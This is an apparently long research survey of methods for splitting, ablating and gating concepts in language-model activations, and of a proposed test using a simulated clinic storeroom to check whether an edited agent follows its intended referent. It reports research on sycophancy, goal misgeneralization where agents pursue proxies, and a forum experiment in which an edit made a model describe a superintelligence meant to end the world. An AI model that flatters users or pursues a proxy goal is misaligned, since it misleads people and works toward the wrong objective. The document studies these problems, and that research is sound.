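One possible way to split a concept is to subtract a shared component from only one of its uses. For example, if a model's judgements of grammar depend partly on whether a sentence describes something good or bad, a researcher can ablate the moral direction while the model judges grammar and leave it intact while the model judges actions.

Another makes two overlapping directions independent. *Mechanistic Decoding of Cognitive Constructs in Large Language Models* (2026) does this by subtracting from a concept's vector $v$ whatever it shares with the other concepts' vectors:

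$$z=(I-P)\,v ,$$

where $P$ projects onto the space that those other vectors span. It then rescales $z$ to length 1. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) instead fits all the vectors together, with a penalty for overlap, and warns that too heavy a penalty will probably produce directions at right angles that no longer detect their concepts. Both methods give the researcher cleaner directions to read and edit along. They don't change the model's own activations, in which the two concepts overlap as before.

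Gating makes the edit depend on the context. In the general form,

$$h' = h+\alpha\,g(h)\,v ,$$

$v$ is the direction to add, $\alpha$ is the strength, and $g(h)$ is a number between 0 and 1 that the researcher computes from the current activation. Subtracting a component in only one use always requires a gate, even if the gate is just the researcher's choice of which prompts to edit.

### A worked example

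Suppose two concepts have unit directions $u_1=(1,0)$ and $u_2=(0.6,0.8)$, whose cosine is 0.6, and later layers read each concept by taking the dot product of the activation with its direction. A signal of 2 along $u_1$ is the activation $(2,0)$, which also reads as 1.2 on $u_2$, although the second concept is absent.

Ablating $u_1$ sends $(2,0)$ to $(0,0)$, which removes the false reading. But a genuine signal of 2 along $u_2$ is the activation $(1.2,1.6)$. Ablation sends it to $(0,1.6)$, and its reading on $u_2$ falls from 2 to 1.28 because ablation removes the part of $u_2$ that lies along $u_1$.

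An oblique projection avoids this loss. SPLINCE, a method by Holstege and colleagues, erases one concept while preserving another's covariance with the activations. If the two concepts' covariances lay along $u_1$ and $u_2$, SPLINCE would send $(x_1,x_2)$ to $(0.75\,x_2,\;x_2)$, which maps $u_1$ to zero and leaves $u_2$ unchanged. Their proof assumes that the two covariances do not share a direction after whitening. If a model represents both uses of a concept along exactly the same direction, no projection can erase one and keep the other.

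SPLINCE still destroys the first concept, so it suits only the contexts that don't need it. To keep both, a researcher could push the two signals apart. Let $V$ have columns $u_1$ and $u_2$, and read the coordinates $c=V^{+}h$ as in a coordinate swap. The edit

$$h' = h+\big((V^{+})^{\top}-V\big)\,c$$

makes the reading on each direction equal to that concept's own coordinate. It sends $(2,0)$ to $(2,-1.5)$ and $(1.2,1.6)$ to $(0,2.5)$.

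| Edit | Signal of 2 along $u_1$: reading on $u_1$ | Same signal: reading on $u_2$ | Signal of 2 along $u_2$: reading on $u_1$ | Same signal: reading on $u_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Ablate $u_1$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.28 |
| Flip $u_1$ | −2 | −1.2 | −1.2 | 0.56 |
| Erase $u_1$, preserve $u_2$ | 0 | 0 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Push apart | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The split in the last row is perfect only if the researcher knows both directions exactly and later layers read along them, and both assumptions are doubtful in a real model. The edit also lengthens the activation by a factor of $1/\sqrt{1-0.6^2}=1.25$. At a cosine of 0.9 the factor would be about 2.3, so closely related concepts would need large and possibly unnatural edits.

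Training the model to keep its concepts apart from the start may work better. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) adds a penalty for overlapping features during training, then swaps animal concepts inside the model. At a high edit strength, accuracy was 72.5% with the strictest penalty and 62.8% without one.

### Moral, grammatical and economic good

*Value Entanglement* (Cho, Li and Leshinskaya, 2026) reports the fullest test of such an edit on a language model. People call a deed, a sentence and a purchase "good" for different reasons, and the researchers suspected that language models might confuse the three kinds of good because their training text uses the same word for all of them.

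The researchers wrote 17 first-person sentences about actions, from giving a kidney to a stranger to attacking a crowd. They then made four versions of each, ranging from no grammatical errors to four or more, which gave 68 sentences in which morality and grammar varied independently. The version of the kidney sentence with the most errors reads "I donating me kidney four save stranger lifes." A second set of 68 kept the grammar correct and added an irrelevant object at one of four price levels. For example, the kidney donor might notice a $25 Casio or a $7,500 Omega on the nurse's wrist.

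Two groups of 67 native English speakers rated the first set from −10 to 10, one group for morality and the other for grammar. People distinguished morality from grammar, with a correlation of .05 between the average ratings. Retail prices served as the standard for the second set. Seven models rated the same sentences.

| Model | Correlation between its moral and grammar ratings |
|---|---|
| Humans | .05 |
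| GPT-3.5 | .58 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | .46 |
| Gemma 2 9B | .33 |
| Mistral Small 24B | .17 |
| GPT-4o mini | .12 |
| Gemini 2.0 | .08 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | .07 |

The first three models differed significantly from humans. Qwen gave a grammar rating of −3.77 to a correct sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop, and 9.29 to one about spending retirement savings on clean water.

The influence ran mostly from morality to the other concepts. Qwen's moral ratings correlated at .97 with human moral ratings and hardly at all with human grammar ratings (.05). Its grammar ratings correlated at .74 with human grammar ratings and at .43 with human moral ratings. Since the human ratings were nearly independent, the ratio of these correlations roughly shows their relative weight, and morality counted a little over half as much as grammar. In Qwen's price ratings, morality counted about three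 times as much as price (correlations of .73 and .24).

When Qwen was given the objects alone, its price ratings correlated at .78 with retail prices. So it had a concept of price, but morality influenced how it applied that concept. If the model had a single crude concept of goodness, price should have influenced its moral ratings about as much as morality influenced its price ratings, and it didn't. This case is therefore a little different from Galileo's division of speed, because "splitting" here means separating two concepts that overlap.

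Some of the confusion about prices may come from the test. The prompt asked for the value of "the purchasable good involved in the scenario", but many sentences mention more than one good. For example, a speaker who spends retirement savings on water projects is dealing with a lot of money, regardless of what the speaker's shoes cost. Even GPT-4o mini, whose price ratings did not correlate with morality, had a correlation of only .48 with retail prices.

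Cho and colleagues next looked for the three kinds of value inside the open models. For each kind, they took 48 pairs of contrasting examples, such as a private island and a camping tent, and used the difference between the average activations as its direction. At layer 21 of Qwen, the test sentences' positions along the moral and grammar directions correlated at .75. The correlation between economic and moral value changed sign, from .37 in an early layer to −.80 at layer 17, so a researcher who measured the overlap at one layer and edited at another could shift the model in the wrong direction.

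They then ablated the morality direction, using each layer's own version of it, and asked the model for its ratings again. Agreement between Qwen's price ratings and retail prices rose from .20 to .55 at the best layer. Its grammar ratings also improved. Agreement with human ratings on a separate set of 464 moral scenarios fell from .92 to .68 in the middle layers. These effects counted as significant only if they also exceeded the change on a control task, rating the sizes of animals. The results for Gemma and Mistral were similar.

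Cho and colleagues also tried flipping the moral component instead of removing it, and found the effects more consistent and selective. This is somewhat surprising, because in the worked example flipping replaces a false reading of 1.2 with a false reading of −1.2. Perhaps removing the component at one layer leaves some moral information that later layers can use, and flipping happens to cancel it.

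Ablating the other directions gave less clear results. Removing the grammar direction made grammar ratings worse and improved moral ratings in some layers, which suggests that the grammar direction also interfered slightly with moral ratings. Removing the economic direction had no consistent effect, probably because the price ratings were already so poor.

The newer closed models did not conflate these values in their ratings, so a model can learn to keep them apart without any edit. Cho and colleagues could not examine those models' internals, but they tested embedding models from OpenAI and Google, which turn a text into a single vector, and found morality and grammar still mixed together. In OpenAI's, the two directions correlated at .58, close to the worked example. The embedding models are separate products from the chat models, so these results are only indirect evidence about how the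 chat models represent value.

### Both halves must survive

Cho and colleagues describe the conflation as "repaired". Under a strict test, however, splitting a concept should improve the use that the old concept served badly without making the other use worse. The edit made Qwen better at prices by making it worse at morality, so it resembles partial elimination of the moral concept more than a division between moral and economic value.

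A defender could reply that there is no need to ablate morality for moral questions, so the edit can be switched on only for price questions. Price agreement would then reach .55 and moral agreement would stay at .92. This is a reasonable way to use the method, and it would pass the test, but the researcher would be supplying the rule by sorting the questions in advance. A harder and more informative test would mix them, for instance by asking in one prompt whether it was wrong to sell fake cancer medicine and what the clock on the wall was worth. The edit would then have to act while the model answers about the clock and stop while it answers about the medicine.

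Correlations can also miss some damage. In the worked example, ablating $u_1$ shrinks every signal along $u_2$ to 64% of its size. The signal would still rank the sentences perfectly, and the correlation would still be perfect, but a model that flags only sentences above a fixed threshold would flag fewer. A test of both halves should therefore include decisions as well as ratings.

Sometimes a model already separates what researchers treat as one concept. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) found that giving in to a user's mistaken claim, agreeing with a correct one and flattering the user are functionally independent in the models it studied. Erasing "sycophancy" as one direction would therefore impose a cruder concept than the model's own.

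### Two senses of one word

Words with two meanings offer a cleaner test, because each meaning appears in different sentences. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, found that fewer than 1% of GPT-2's neurons responded very differently to two senses of a word, such as the bank that lends money and the bank of a river. They replaced the activations of such neurons with their average values, at the word's position in every layer, and measured the change in perplexity, which rises as a model's predictions get worse. The table covers 53 words, with the same number of neurons in each group.

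| Neurons replaced | Change on sense A sentences | Change on sense B sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Selective for sense A | +0.55 | −0.10 |
| Selective for sense B | +0.10 | +2.62 |
| Same response to both senses | −0.07 | +0.17 |
| Random | −0.64 | −0.32 |

The result for sense B is convincing, since one half got worse and the other barely changed. The result for sense A is weaker, because replacing random neurons changed perplexity on the same sentences more, and in the opposite direction. Ait Hou and Hwa measured both halves, so their study is a better template than most. But their intervention damaged one sense while sparing the other, and it did not improve any use of the word.

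They also used ROME to edit the model's weights, trying to change its predictions for one sense without affecting the other. Restricting the edit to neurons that separate the senses raised a selectivity score from 0.519 to 0.540. The gain was statistically reliable but small, so knowing which neurons distinguish two senses does not yet make it easy to edit only one sense.

### Feature splitting in sparse autoencoders

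A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary of directions:

$$x \approx x_0+\sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i .$$

Each direction $d_i$ has an activation $f_i(x)\geq 0$, which is zero for most inputs. Researchers call a direction together with its activation a latent. When they train a larger dictionary on the same model, several narrower latents often replace one broad latent. This is called feature splitting. For example, a latent for punctuation may split into latents for commas, full stops and question marks (*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025)).

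The language model itself hasn't changed, although this sounds like the splitting of a concept. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) describes feature splitting with a simple mathematical model. A parent latent has direction $d$ and activation $z$. Its children all have the same direction $d$, but the inputs are divided among them, so child $i$ has activation $z$ on the inputs in its set $A_i$ and zero elsewhere. For any input, the children's contributions add up to $zd$, exactly what the parent contributed. In this model, feature splitting adds a rule for which child is active on which inputs, but no new direction.

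The rule still lets an editor subtract a shared component in one use only, because subtracting child 1's contribution alone removes the component along $d$ for inputs in $A_1$ and leaves it for all others. This does not show that the later layers distinguish $A_1$ from $A_2$. They receive $zd$ either way, and if they treat all punctuation alike, the broad category is the one that matters for behaviour.

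A related problem, feature absorption, can make such edits incomplete. Suppose a general feature has direction $w_1$, a specific one has direction $w_2$ at right angles to it, and the specific feature occurs only with the general one, as "dog" occurs only with "animal". On a text about dogs, the activation is $w_1+w_2$. Two separate latents would each have activation 1, for a total of 2. A single latent pointing along $w_1+w_2$ reconstructs the same vector with an activation of $\sqrt2\approx1.41$. Training penalises the total, so it favours the single latent, and the "animal" latent doesn't activate on dogs. Removing the "animal" latent would therefore leave the animal component in every text about dogs.

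Researchers often measure absorption on a spelling task, where a latent for a given first letter should respond to every word that begins with it. They use a probe to find the direction for the letter, then count the words on which the main latents fail (*Tree SAE* (2026)). *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports average absorption rates of up to about 0.35, with higher rates in larger and sparser dictionaries. A larger dictionary therefore makes finer distinctions, but its latents for general concepts are less reliable.

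A larger dictionary also doesn't guarantee the right distinctions. In *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) tested dictionaries for GPT-2 on 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a word. The word has the same meaning in half the pairs, as when "space" means a gap both times, and different meanings in the other half. A good dictionary should give the same strongest latent for both sentences when the meanings match and different ones when they differ. Scoring only the pairs with different meanings is misleading, because a dictionary that responds at random does best on them. Accuracy improved with dictionary size but levelled off at about 64 times the size of the activation.

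Ait Hou and Hwa found a similar limit. Between 18% and 36% of the latents that responded to an ambiguous word responded to both of its senses, and the share was nearly the same in a dictionary four times larger. Changing the training may help more than adding latents. *MetaSAEs* (2026) penalises latents that are easy to reconstruct from other latents, and reports that a latent which had mixed "too" meaning "excessively" with "too" meaning "also" was replaced by two latents, one for each meaning.

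A latent that mixes two concepts can still be useful if it responds to them at different strengths. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025) scale each activation down by the probability that the unwanted concept produced it, based on the range of activations that concept typically produces. With this method, editing the autoencoder's latents was more precise than editing the model's own neurons in 38 of 40 comparisons, but in only 19 of 40 when they switched the relevant units off completely.

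### Gating an edit on context

Other methods use the model's current activation to determine when, or how strongly, to edit. Conditional activation steering (CAST) uses one vector for the behaviour to add and another for the condition that should trigger it. It adds the behaviour vector only when the activation's cosine similarity to the condition vector exceeds a threshold (*Don't Lose Focus*, 2026). DSAS replaces the threshold with a probe whose output sets the strength of the edit.

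*GAPS* (Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues, 2026) adds gates for individual neurons. One gate keeps only neurons whose activations reliably separate the unwanted concept from the wanted one. The other acts on a neuron only when its current activation is more likely under the unwanted concept. When Gemma 3 4B was given prompts that tend to draw out toxic text, 6.52% of its continuations were toxic. At a fixed limit on lost capability, DSAS reduced this to 3.52%, and DSAS with the extra gates reduced it to 0.48%.

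The same team tried to remove seven ordinary concepts, including "church" and "balloon", only where the context evokes them. These concepts were harder to remove. CAST alone left 65% of the original concept score in Gemma, and CAST with the neuron gates left 49%, while the model's score on a general knowledge test hardly changed (0.586 before and 0.582 after). This shows that a gate can limit collateral damage, but not that it can split a concept, because the researchers tested general ability and not a neighbouring use of the same concept. A split would, for example, remove "church" the building and leave "church" the institution.

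A gate's usefulness also depends on how well it detects the context. Lampinen and colleagues found that one steering edit can have opposite effects early and late in a conversation, so a gate fitted on short prompts might open at the right moment and still steer the model in the wrong direction.

### Supplying a distinction by training

All of these edits depend on a difference that the activations already contain. Cruz and Aji (2026), in *Sense Representations Are Inducible Interfaces*, come closer to adding one. They leave a small model, SmolLM2-360M, frozen and train a side path that gives each token several "sense" vectors. The path adds its output $M$ to the model's final activation $B$ through a gate $g$ that starts at zero:

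$$H=B+gM .$$

The combined model is therefore identical to the original at first, and training opens the path only where it helps prediction. Perplexity was 25.1 before training and 25.09 after. When Cruz and Aji instead forced all predictions to pass through the sense vectors, perplexity rose to between 196 and 357. The new distinctions had to supplement the old representation because they could not carry all of its information.

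The sense vectors for "article" separate its use for a published piece from its legal use, among others. To test them, Cruz and Aji multiplied one sense vector by 1.2 and checked whether the model became more likely to offer the substitutes that people had suggested for the word in a given sentence. It did in 89.8% of 5,161 cases, compared with about half for a randomly chosen sense. On average, the probability of those substitutes rose by only about 0.1%. The test scored only the meaning that the sentence called for, so it doesn't show whether the edit preserved the word's other meanings.

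## Testing whether behaviour follows the intended referent

Most of the tests described so far compare a model's answers before and after an edit. A goal needs a different test, because an agent can answer questions correctly in its new terms and still act on the wrong thing. The online essay *Symbol/Referent Confusions in Language Model Alignment Experiments* gives one reason to distrust the answers, which is that people give a model's words their usual meaning even though nothing may connect those words to the things they usually refer to. An edit makes this worse, because a model whose concepts of insulin and saline have traded places may report that the insulin is cold after it has cooled the saline. A test of a goal therefore has to record what happens to the objects, whatever the model writes about them.

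### Building the test

The test has four steps.

1. Fix the referent. Before any edit, the researcher writes down which thing in the world the goal is about, in terms that do not depend on the model's concepts. In a simulated environment, this can be a hidden identifier on each object.
2. Write cases that separate the candidates. These are the referent, the old description of it, and a proxy, meaning something that has usually gone along with the referent. Each should point to a different object.
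3. Edit the concept, and run the same cases with and without the edit.
4. Sort each run into one of four outcomes. The agent follows the referent, follows the old description, follows the proxy, or breaks down, which covers doing nothing, choosing some other object and writing gibberish.

The researcher has to specify the intended referent before testing the model, because almost any choice the model makes can look like a reasonable reading of the goal once the researcher has seen it.

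The second step takes the most work, and a definition from reinforcement learning (training an agent by rewarding it) helps with it. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, use the example of a mouse that searches mazes for cheese, which usually lies in one corner. "Go to the corner" is then a proxy for "go to the cheese". Let $V^{R}(\pi;\theta)$ be the reward that a policy $\pi$ (a rule for acting) can expect in situation $\theta$ under the true goal $R$, and let $V^{\tilde R}(\pi;\theta)$ be the same under the proxy. The situation cannot tell the two goals apart if

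$$\arg\max_{\pi}V^{\tilde R}(\pi;\theta)\subseteq\arg\max_{\pi}V^{R}(\pi;\theta),$$

which means that every best way of pursuing the proxy is also a best way of pursuing the true goal. The situation distinguishes the goals by a margin $C$ if some policy that is best for the proxy falls more than $C$ short of the best possible result under the true goal.

In a good test case, the best action under each candidate referent is a poor action under the other two. Otherwise, the agent's choice may not show which one it is pursuing. For example, an agent that can carry two objects might take both the intended referent and the proxy.

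Most of the test has to consist of cases where the intended referent and the proxy differ. If they coincide in 95% of cases, an agent that always follows the proxy will succeed at least 95% of the time. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that such an agent can still count as nearly optimal in training if the share of distinguishing situations is no larger than the error that training tolerates.

Experiments on robots show that two candidate referents can be hard to tell apart. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied six vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output a robot's movements. They first moved the requested object and kept the instruction the same. Five models almost always sent the arm to where the object had stood in training, and the sixth, $\pi_{0.5}$, usually did. The arm had always gone to that place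 in that scene during training, so the instruction might have had no effect, or it might have triggered a remembered location. Zhang and colleagues therefore kept the scene the same and requested a different object. Three models still sent the arm to the scene's usual place. The other three mostly sent it to where the newly requested object had stood in training.

By a loose count, $\pi_{0.5}$ reached the moved object in 42 of 200 episodes. But in two of the five tasks, the object's new position was the training position for another task, so the arm could have gone there by repeating a trained movement. They also discarded those cases, which reduced the count to 29.

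### Keeping a patient's insulin cold

Suppose a language model runs the storeroom of a simulated clinic and is told to keep a patient's insulin cold. The fridge fails on a hot day. A cool box holds one item, and the storeroom contains six.

| Item | Role in the test |
|---|---|
| A grey pen of insulin with only a pharmacy code on it. The patient's notes record that the patient injects from it before meals. | Intended referent |
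| A vial with "insulin" on its label. A note beside it explains that staff refilled it with water for injection practice. | Old description |
| Eye drops on the top shelf, where the insulin stood in every earlier task | Proxy |
| A bag of saline, a box of dressings and a bottle of cough syrup | None |

An agent that picks at random cools each of the first three items one time in six, and breaks down half the time. Without the notes, no agent could know that the pen holds the insulin, and a failure would show only that the case was unfair. Some agents will stop to ask which item to save, which is a sensible response when a concept no longer fits. A simulated nurse who replies "use your judgement" keeps the run going until the agent chooses.

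The edits should change how the model represents the items but not how it represents the instruction. An agent that revises its concepts must still apply its original instruction to a world it now describes differently.

The researcher erases the concept of insulin by applying LEACE at every layer to the tokens that describe the items, so that no linear probe can tell insulin from other drugs there. An agent that follows the referent then has to identify the pen from other information, such as the note about injections before meals. Following the old description is still easy, because the agent can match the word on the vial to the same word in the instruction without any concept of insulin. Choosing the pen is weaker evidence than it seems, because the edit may have left information that identifies the pen.

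**Splitting insulin by type.** The patient needs two pens, a rapid-acting insulin for meals and a long-acting one for the night, so the researcher fixes the referent as both pens. The box holds two items. The edit moves the two types apart along a second direction. If the model's old concept centred on injections at mealtimes, an agent that follows the old description will save only the rapid-acting pen. Leaving the instruction unedited is important here, because moving the word "insulin" there towards one type would determine in advance which type the goal applies to.

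After a coordinate swap on the items, the model represents the insulin pen as saline and the bag of saline as insulin. An agent that follows the old description now cools the bag, because the model represents it as insulin. An agent that follows the referent still cools the pen, perhaps because the notes connect it to the patient.

A swap at every position would invalidate this test. The later layers would represent both the item named in the instruction and the pen as saline, so the agent would cool the pen just as before, and its success would not be evidence that it tracked the referent. A one-way replacement such as MidSteer's would cause a different problem, because the model would represent both the pen and the bag as saline and could not use that concept to choose between them.

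### What a control edit adds

Almost any edit can make an agent worse at its task, so the test needs a control edit, as in amnesic probing. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Outcome | No edit | Edit to the insulin concept | Control edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cools the pen (follows the referent) | 92% | 60% | 90% |
| Cools the vial labelled "insulin" (follows the old description) | 3% | 25% | 3% |
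| Cools the eye drops (follows the proxy) | 2% | 5% | 3% |
| Does anything else (breaks down) | 3% | 10% | 4% |

Success falls by 32 points after the concept edit and by 2 points after the control edit. The researcher can attribute the difference, 30 points, to the concept:

$$(92-60)-(92-90)=30 .$$

Compared with the control, success fell by 30 points, while the other rows show that the vial rose by 22, the eye drops by 2 and breakdown by 6. The agent mostly kept pursuing a goal but attached it to the label. If breakdown had risen by all 30 points, success would have fallen by the same amount, but the better explanation would be that the edit had damaged the agent's ability to act.

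With 200 cases per condition, the standard error of the difference between 60% and 90% is about 4 points, so the true effect probably lies between 22 and 38 points. Running both edits on the same cases would narrow this range. Using several control edits would show how much the effect varies between harmless edits.

The most common control is a random direction. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) uses one to test a direction that affects whether a model declines to answer. The paper draws each number in the control from a normal distribution and scales the result to length 1. In a space of $d$ dimensions, two such directions usually have a cosine of around $1/\sqrt d$. That is about 0.02 in Qwen3-4B, which has 2,560 dimensions, and the paper reports the same figure. Pushing activations further along the random direction had no clear effect on how often the model abstained.

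As with concept scrubbing, the control for an edit to several directions should match the edit's rank and, ideally, its size. *The Pain Axis* (2026) describes a rank-matched control and also shows how a null result can be uninformative. The researchers removed directions associated with pain from models that already showed no distress on neutral prompts, so there was little distress to reduce. The insulin test likewise needs a high success rate before the edit.

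A control edit is more convincing when it changes the model's output but leaves the behaviour under study mostly unchanged. In *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), ablating a random direction at every layer altered the text of 42 of 50 responses in one half of the experiment and 44 of 50 in the other. The number of responses showing the behaviour fell only from 21 to 19 in one half and stayed the same in the other.

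Controls can also show that an edit with a small apparent effect works no better than a random one. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) steered an agent in a grid world towards a particular move. The agent made that move 3.6% of the time, and did so just as often after a random edit of the same size.

A random direction may be too easy a comparison, since it usually represents nothing the model uses. A second control edits an unrelated concept, such as "dressing". *When Does the Concept of "Dog" Emerge in an Audio LLM?* (2026) compares edits to the concept "dog" with edits along the direction for "vehicle" and along random directions. For swaps between "dog" and "cat", the control swapped "sound" and "vehicle". The matching control for insulin and saline would swap two other items in the room, such as the dressings and the cough syrup. *Knowing,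 and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) adds a third control, the direction for the true answer. The main edit removed the direction for a false answer that a model kept giving. Removing the direction for the true answer, an unrelated word or a random vector instead corrected none of 25 prompts.

Two more checks test the agent's abilities. The researcher can measure general competence on tasks unrelated to medicine, much as Cho and colleagues had their edited models rate the sizes of animals. To check that the agent still understands the task, the researcher can also ask it what the cool box is for and how many items fit in it. Questions about insulin can't test this, because the edit is supposed to change their answers. A better check is to run the same task with a different object. If the agent can still keep a vaccine cold when the fridge fails, the edit hasn't damaged its grasp of fridges,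 heat or instructions.

The test should also vary the layout of the room. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tests an agent on rearranged grids that are no harder than the originals. Moving the pen and the vial around the storeroom would similarly show whether the agent habitually takes whatever the text mentions first.

### The nearest real experiments

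No published experiment seems to edit a concept inside a language model and then check the goal the model pursues against a referent fixed in advance. Some experiments on other kinds of network come close, and some on language models do part of this.

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) is the closest work on goals. It studies a network that other researchers had trained to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always in the top-right 5 × 5 corner. When it was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes towards the corner. The cheese is the intended referent and the corner is the proxy. The game records the cheese's position regardless of what happens inside the network.

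Mini and colleagues studied about 5,000 mazes in which the path to the cheese and the path to the corner divide at some square. Three distances, including the one from that square to the cheese, predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether the network would reach the cheese. Always guessing success was right 71.4% of the time. The network therefore seems to have pursued two goals, with the surroundings helping to determine which one it followed.

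They then computed a "cheese vector" by running the network on the same maze with and without the cheese, and subtracting the second set of activations from the first. When they subtracted this vector during later runs in 100 mazes, the network became much less likely to turn towards the cheese. In one maze that they mapped in detail, it mostly carried on towards the top right instead. In terms of the four outcomes, the edit moved behaviour from the referent to the proxy. Adding the cheese vector had no effect.

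Mini and colleagues found that subtracting the vector often had the same effect as taking the cheese out of the maze. The edit may therefore have left the network's goal unchanged and only stopped it from detecting the cheese, rather than removing the goal itself. Erasing the concept of insulin raises the same ambiguity, because an agent that no longer recognises the pen might still cool any insulin it did recognise.

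They also redirected the network. Eleven of the 128 channels at one layer tracked the position of the cheese. When they filled these channels with values from a maze with the cheese elsewhere, the most likely move at the dividing square changed in 40% of 200 mazes. It changed in 11% when the values came from a different maze with the cheese in the same place. This is a good control because both edits overwrite the same channels and differ mainly in whether the position of the cheese changes. Setting one of 32,768 activations to a high value could also draw the network to some chosen spots, but not all. Moving the real cheese worked better than any edit, so the network must have had other ways of tracking it.

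The maze network can't read, so that experiment has no counterpart to the old description. Robot models do take instructions, and *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) comes closest to the full test. The researchers wrote down in advance what each edit should do. For example, in one run an apple is on the left, a banana is on the right, and the instruction is to pick up the apple. In a second run, the objects have traded places and the instruction is to pick up the banana, so the arm goes left in both runs. The researchers copied activations from the second run into the first. If the copied part represents an object, the arm should now go right, where the banana is in the first scene. If it represents a place, the arm should still go left.

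Copying the noun's activations in the early layers could send the arm to the banana. So this part of the model represented which object to pick up, and the model then located that object in the current scene. In the narrow band of later layers that the movement-generating part of the model relies on most, the same kind of copy moved the arm at most about 2% of the way towards the other object. By then, the model had converted the object's identity into a location.

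The study is a limited test of goals. It used 13 pairs of objects and only the first moment of each episode, and it scored the path the model predicted, before any object was picked up. The edit also replaced one object with another without changing the model's categories.

Where a researcher edits can therefore determine which outcome appears. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, copied activations from one task into the movement-generating part of $\pi_{0.5}$ while it worked on another task in another scene. It followed the old task's path in 99.6% of 1,968 episodes. On a real robot arm, they recorded activations as the arm picked up a block, then moved that block 10–15 cm. With the recorded activations copied in, the arm closed at the block's old position in all 50 trials, picking up the wrong block or nothing. The edit transferred the location but not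 the object. A researcher who edited only at that depth could conclude that the robot never tracks objects, while editing only the noun might suggest that it always does.

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, asked Gemma 3 27B to choose between pairs of tasks from a pool of 6,000, and used its choices to give each task a score. They then trained a linear probe to predict the scores from the model's activations. At layer 23, they added the probe's direction to the tokens of the first task and subtracted it from the tokens of the second. As they varied the strength from −6% to +6% of the typical length of an activation, the chance that the model chose the first task rose from about 1% to about 99%. A random direction of the same size had no effect. They chose the strength range after seeing the results, but an effect this large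 probably doesn't depend on that choice.

The direction seems to represent how much the model favours something in its current role. Gilg and colleagues found that it also steered the choices of an "evil" character they had prompted the model to play, whose preferences were slightly opposed to the default assistant's. The experiment didn't test reference, because it measured which task the model picked and not whether it then pursued a goal correctly. But the result suggests another check for the insulin test, which is to measure how much the edit to the insulin concept overlaps with the preference direction. An edit that overlaps might make the pen less attractive to the agent without changing what the agent takes the pen to be.

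A July 2026 forum post by a newcomer to the field describes a more dramatic result. The writer gave Qwen3.6-27B a description of an invented superintelligence and had it complete a sentence about the purpose its creators gave it. The model answered that the purpose was to help humanity achieve lasting peace. After the writer removed a single token direction, labelled "China", from layers 35 and above, or from a wider band that included them, the model answered that the purpose was to end the world. Swapping "peace" for "banana" or "triangle" made the superintelligence a paperclip maximiser, a standard example of a machine with a disastrous goal, but swapping it for "apple", "chair" or "Wednesday" did not.

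It is hard to conclude much from one prompt. These results came from a setting in which the model always picks its most likely next word. The post also reports 20 samples at each of several levels of randomness. At the lowest level, the exact sentence about the end of the world appeared in all 20 samples after the ablation, but also in 5 of 20 with no edit. At a slightly higher level, it appeared in 8 of 20, and from a middling level upwards it never did. Counting exact matches misses other sentences with the same meaning, but the unedited model was evidently already close to the darker ending. A small change may have been enough to produce it, and the post doesn't test this with a random direction of the same size.

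The larger problem is that the sentence describes a character's goal. One reader replied that the model appears to be writing science fiction, where both benevolent and murderous machines are common. The model wasn't pursuing peace before the edit or destruction after it, and there was no real object that the edit could have led it to treat differently.

### Goals from the prompt and goals from training

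The clinic's instruction is in the prompt, whereas the maze network learned its goals in training. This difference affects where to edit, what to compare the result with, and how to find the referent.

A goal in the prompt stays available to the model for as long as the text does. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues, 2026) studied a 32-billion-parameter coding model that had to carry out a list of two to four operations in order. The paper found 122 attention heads, the components that let a model look back at earlier tokens, whose output represented the next operation on the list. A transformer carries no running memory from one token to the next, so the paper proposes that the model keeps rereading the list, comparing it with the code written so far and picking out what remains.

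To test this, they gave the model two prompts that shared their first two operations and differed in the third. Once the model had completed the first two, they replaced the information that a broader set of 250 attention heads retrieved from the list with what those heads would have retrieved in the other prompt. The model then wrote the other prompt's third operation in about 94% of cases, even when the two prompts called for different programming languages. Transferring the information about progress worked in about 57% of cases, compared with about 3% for random heads.

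For the clinic, this means that editing the instruction's tokens amounts to giving a different instruction, which is another reason to edit only the items. It also means a single edit late in the run will probably fail, because the model can go back to the text. Sen Sharma and colleagues also found considerable redundancy. When they blocked the 122 heads from reading the list, the model still carried out most operations, and performance dropped sharply only when they blocked 250.

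An agent can also reread its own written reasoning. Okcu and colleagues added a sentence to their agent's reasoning asserting that its second-choice move was correct. The agent switched to that move in 62.5% of cases when it had been very sure of its first choice, and in every case when it had been fairly unsure. Replacing the activations at the last 12 tokens of reasoning redirected it in only 20.8% of cases. The concept edit therefore has to be in place before the agent begins to reason, or the agent will already have written conclusions that depend on the old concept.

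When the goal is given in the prompt, the researcher can compare the edit with a description of the same change in words. For example, the researcher can leave the model unedited and add to the prompt that the pharmacy now supplies this patient's insulin in a grey pen. If the model cools the pen when told about the change but not after the edit, the edit probably failed to reproduce how the model uses the same information. The researcher can also easily create a control task by replacing "insulin" with "vaccine" in the instruction.

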